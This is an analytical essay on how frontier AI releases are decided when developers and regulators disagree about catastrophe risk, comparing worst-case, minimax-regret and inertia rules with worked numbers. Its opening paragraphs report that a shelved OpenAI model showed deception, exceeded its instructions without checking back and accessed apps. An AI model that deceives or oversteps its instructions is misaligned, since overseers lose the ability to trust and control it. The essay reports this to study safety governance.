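On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

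Dangerous abilities alone had not stopped OpenAI from releasing an earlier model. At the start of September, the company judged that the original Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the model the company's first "Critical" cybersecurity rating, which called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI launched it that month. GPT-6.1 was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). That independence would also have given people fewer chances to notice when the model deceived them.

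In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several delays. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. It had also limited its staff's use of one model, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that attributes the postponement to a higher standard for alignment and security, not to any incident.

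These decisions have different defaults, though some news reports merged them. The release pause lasts until the classifiers improve, whereas pretraining goes ahead in January unless the company is dissatisfied with its progress. Earlier in the year, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed specific danger thresholds. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on.

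*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

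OpenAI's leaders proposed a more general rule on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that the rules should apply to all AI companies, because one that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The proposal does not specify the exact limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

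| Decision | Who decides | Whose estimate of the risk | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI's, from its own tests | Hold until a model meets the bar |
| Pause general release | Anthropic | Anthropic's, from tests of its classifiers | Hold until the classifiers improve |
| Delay pretraining | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Train from January unless dissatisfied |
| Release the strongest internal models (under debate) | Executives at both companies | Disputed among employees | Internal use |
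| Set capability limits (proposed) | AI companies together | Not settled | Stop at each limit until safeguards are adequate |

### The same numbers under different rules

Suppose a developer can release a model to everyone, release it in stages, or hold it back. Full release gains $10 billion if all goes well and loses $1 trillion in a catastrophe. Staged release gains $4 billion if all goes well and loses $100 billion in a catastrophe. Holding the model back gains and loses nothing in either case. The developer puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the regulator puts it at 5%.

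| Option | Value at 0.1% | Value at 2.55% (equal average) | Value at 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +8.99 | −15.76 | −40.50 | 40.50 |
| Staged release | +3.90 | +1.35 | −1.20 | 5.09 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.99 |

No pair of options gets a verdict, because each pair's break-even probability lies between the two estimates. Full release is better than staged release only if the probability is below 0.66%, and better than holding back only if it is below 0.99%. Staged release is better than holding back only if the probability is below 3.85%.

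Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the **worst-case rule** its modern form in 1989. It favours holding back here, because the other two options are worth less than 0 at the regulator's estimate. Many people show similar caution by preferring to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mix. But the rule can lead the planner to forgo very large benefits. If full release brought a benefit of 50 instead of 10, it would be worth 49 at the developer's estimate and −2.5 at the regulator's, so the planner would still hold back.

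The **minimax regret** rule, which dates to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option under the same belief. If the developer is right, the regret is 8.99 for holding back and 5.09 for staged release. If the regulator is right, the regret is 40.5 for full release and 1.2 for staged release. The planner therefore chooses staged release, whose largest regret is 5.09.

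Minimax regret is odd in that an option the planner rejects can change her choice between the others. Suppose she could also hold the model back and pay for a defence programme, worth −10 at 0.1% and +9 at 5%. Its largest regret is about 19, so she wouldn't choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of staged release to 10.2 and that of holding back only to 9, so she would now hold back.

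**Averaging the estimates equally** gives a probability of 2.55%, at which staged release is worth 1.35 and is again the best option. It remains best for any weight on the developer's estimate between about 24% and 89%, so having a middle option makes the dispute over weights less important. Both this result and the one for minimax regret depend on staged release limiting the loss to 100. If thieves could steal the model during the first stage and cause the full loss of 1,000, holding back would be best under both rules.

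Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend non-intervention as the default for markets. Under that default, the developer would release the model to everyone, and the regulator would expect society to lose 40.5.

### Which option is the status quo?

The economist Truman Bewley proposed another rule in 1986, which he called the inertia assumption. Under it, someone who can't settle on a single probability should leave the status quo only for an option that is better under every belief in the set.

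In the example, the planner's decision depends entirely on the model's current release status. If nobody has released the model, she keeps holding it back, because staged release is worse at 5%. If a staged release is already under way, she neither expands nor stops it. If the model is already public, she leaves it public, because withdrawing it would lose 8.99 at the developer's estimate.

A developer could exploit Bewley's rule by releasing a model before the regulator had assessed it, because the regulator would then have to show that withdrawal was better even by the developer's estimate of the risk. In June, the US government restricted models that were already in use, so the rule would have favoured leaving them available unless withdrawal also looked better by Anthropic's estimate.

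The status quo is ambiguous even for a new model. It could be the physical position, in which nobody outside the company has the model, or the legal position, in which the company may be free to release it and a ban would be the change. Non-intervention makes the legal position the default. If a release can't be reversed, the physical position seems a better starting point, because a planner who holds the model back can still release it later. That argument is weaker when delay has serious drawbacks or a rival is about to release something similar.

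OpenAI has moved towards putting the burden of proof on developers. It published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the cancellation. The paper states that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration.

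In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) also wants developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. He warns against applying a fixed limit to each release. If each release had a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. A cost-benefit test is less vulnerable to this problem because each release needs enough benefit to justify its own risk. But developers could still approve too many releases if they counted the whole benefit of AI each time, instead of only the benefit the new model added.

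The results of all these rules also depend on valuing holding back at zero. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, for example. Suppose that internal use still caused a loss of 30 in a catastrophe, and that the figure of 100 for staged release already included this. At 5%, holding back would then be worth −1.5, compared with −1.2 for staged release. Staged release would beat holding back under every mixture, and both the worst-case rule and Bewley's rule would favour it. A deployment rule should therefore specify whether "hold back" means internal use or no use at all, since the two can lead to different decisions.

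### A ban until scientists agree

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban as the explicit default. Superintelligence would not be developed until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

This resembles Bewley's rule with "not built" as the status quo, because both favour waiting when people disagree. But scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe, not merely that its benefits outweighed its risks. If every stakeholder in the worked example put the probability of catastrophe at 0.5%, full release would pass the belief-neutral criterion, with a value of 4.95 against 3.48 for staged release. Supporters of the ban might not consider a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 safe.

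The Statement is less demanding than Bewley's rule in another respect, because a broad consensus can include a few dissenters, whereas under Bewley's rule a single stakeholder who puts the risk at 5% could block the release. The requirement for public support also lets people reject the project because of their values, even if they accept the scientists' estimates.

Amodei (2026) would put the burden of proof on those who want to stop AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants to slow it down. He believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If experts remained divided between risk estimates of 0.1% and 5%, the Statement's ban would stay in force, while Anthropic could carry on as long as its own belief didn't change.

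### Exaggerating to block a verdict

Stakeholders who know how the rule works may not report their real estimates. Suppose ten stakeholders honestly put the risk between 0.1% and 0.5%, so that full release passes under every mixture. If one of them is a rival company that wants to delay the product, it can prevent a verdict by claiming 5%.

The other rules can also reward exaggeration. In the original example, the regulator could get the model held back by claiming a probability above 7.6% if the planner uses an equal average, or above 12.5% if it uses minimax regret. The developer has less room to understate the risk because probabilities can't go below zero. Even if it claimed zero risk, the average would fall only to 2.5%, and the planner would still choose staged release.

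One reply is to drop the highest and lowest estimates before testing the rest. If the rival among the ten claims 5%, the planner drops that claim, and the highest remaining estimate is 0.5%, which was reported honestly. Claiming 50% instead would make no difference. But two stakeholders who both claimed 5% could still block the release, and if there were only two stakeholders, trimming would leave no estimates to test.

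Trimming also discards the estimate of a lone stakeholder who is right. An engineer who has found a real flaw in the safeguards may give a much higher estimate than everyone else because she knows more. Before dropping an outlier, the planner should let the person who gave it present evidence and let the others revise their estimates. If the flaw is real, several estimates should rise, and trimming will no longer remove the concern.

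Another reply is to give more influence to people with good forecasting records. The Brier score penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance but claims 50% should expect a penalty (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16 higher than if they had said 10%.

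For rare disasters, though, the incentive to report honestly is tiny. Someone who believes 0.1% and claims 5% expects an extra penalty of only 0.0024. They could also build an excellent record on ordinary questions and then lie about the one release they wanted to stop. Detecting the lie from release outcomes would be slow, because the evidence would favour 0.1% over 5% by 20 to 1 only after about 60 comparable releases without a catastrophe. If 5% were correct, there would be a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe in 60 such releases.

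Actions that require a company to give something up can be better evidence of sincerity than the numbers it states, but it can be hard to tell how much it is giving up. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway.

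The effect on safety may also be small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because other research continues. He expects a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. In Lifland's model, continuing this practice as AI took over more of the company's research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

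### Whose estimates count

Adding a stakeholder can widen the set of reasonable beliefs but never narrow it, so it can remove a verdict but not create one. Whoever chooses the stakeholders can therefore produce a verdict by leaving people out. If only the developer's engineers count, and they all put the risk at 0.1%, full release passes. If only the regulator's staff count, and they all put it at 5%, the verdict is to hold back.

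Under the basic criterion, a 3% estimate has the same effect whether one person or a million people give it. This protects minority views and makes it pointless to pack a panel with people who agree. If the planner trims extreme estimates, however, the number of people behind each estimate matters, and a company could add friendly panel members so that the planner trims its critics' estimates as extreme.

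Employees have some of the best evidence about a model's risks, because they work with models that outsiders can't see. They may also own shares that would gain value from a successful release, so those who oppose a release despite owning shares are more credible than those who support it. But anonymous comments to reporters can't establish how many employees hold a view or what probability of harm they would give.

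Outside evaluators could add a more independent estimate. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given staff from the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators can see much of the evidence and may have less to gain from a release. But a company that chooses and pays its own evaluators has an incentive to choose lenient ones, so a regulator should have some say in the choice.

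Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, using a defined process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still supports giving the government this power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products in the public interest.

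The public will bear much of the harm, but it is hard to say what its consent would require. Häggström points out that giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, while anything less exposes some people to a risk they never accepted. He concludes that medical informed consent is a poor model for such decisions and favours democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. A survey could give a planner the public's probability estimates, but it would not provide that kind of consent.

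A regulator can make manipulation harder by choosing the stakeholders before anyone knows which model they will judge. It could reserve places for the developer, outside evaluators, operators of vulnerable infrastructure and a random sample of the public, and require them all to publish their reasons. Someone would still have to decide which groups got a place, but couldn't easily tailor the list to one release.

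### Looking for a deployment everyone accepts

Stakeholders may not have to state probabilities. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) describes a procedure in which they say only whether they would accept a proposed deployment. The proposal can be a mixture, such as sending 90% of requests to a powerful model and 10% to a safer one. Each stakeholder accepts it if its expected value, by their own standards, reaches their minimum.

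In one example, three stakeholders consider three options, and each option is unacceptable to at least one of them, but all three accept a mixture that uses the options 25%, 60% and 15% of the time. When someone rejects a proposal, the algorithm works out that person's limits by testing mixtures of options they accept and options they reject until it finds where their answer changes. It either finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that none exists.

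Suppose the developer in the worked example insists on an expected gain of at least 3, while the regulator will tolerate an expected loss of up to 1. The regulator rejects the planned staged release, which it values at −1.2, and the developer rejects holding back. If benefits and harms shrink in proportion to the size of the release, the developer would value a staged release at 80% of the planned size at about 3.1, and the regulator would value it at −0.96. Both would accept that release, or any size between about 77% and 83%. If the regulator tolerated no expected loss, it would accept only holding back, which the developer rejects, so they could not agree.

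This procedure is useful for finding compromises, but it can't replace the belief-neutral criterion. Stakeholders judge each proposal by their own beliefs, so spurious unanimity can return, as it would if the two duellists both accepted the duel. Stakeholders could also dishonestly reject an acceptable proposal in the hope of getting a better one. And anyone with a high enough minimum can still block every proposal. Choosing the proposal that the most stakeholders accept would avoid that veto, but Choo and colleagues show that finding it is computationally hard in general, even when the algorithm is given everyone's standards.

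If no acceptable mixture exists, Choo and colleagues recommend adding better options, such as new safeguards, instead of searching for a compromise among the old ones. Suppose a delay would lower the value of release by 0.5 but let the developer cut both risk estimates by 90%. Releasing the model to everyone after the delay would then be worth 9.4 at the developer's new estimate and 4.45 at the regulator's. This is better than any of the three original options under every mixture, so there would be a verdict.

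Amodei's case for slowing down rests on a similar idea. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the view that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, and probably international coordination. They therefore disagree about how much time safeguards need as well as about how dangerous AI is. If the regulator in the example thought the delay would reduce the risk only from 5% to 4%, it would value release afterwards at −30.9, and there would again be no verdict. Release after the delay would beat holding back only if the developer convinced the regulator that the new safeguards had brought the risk below about 0.94%.
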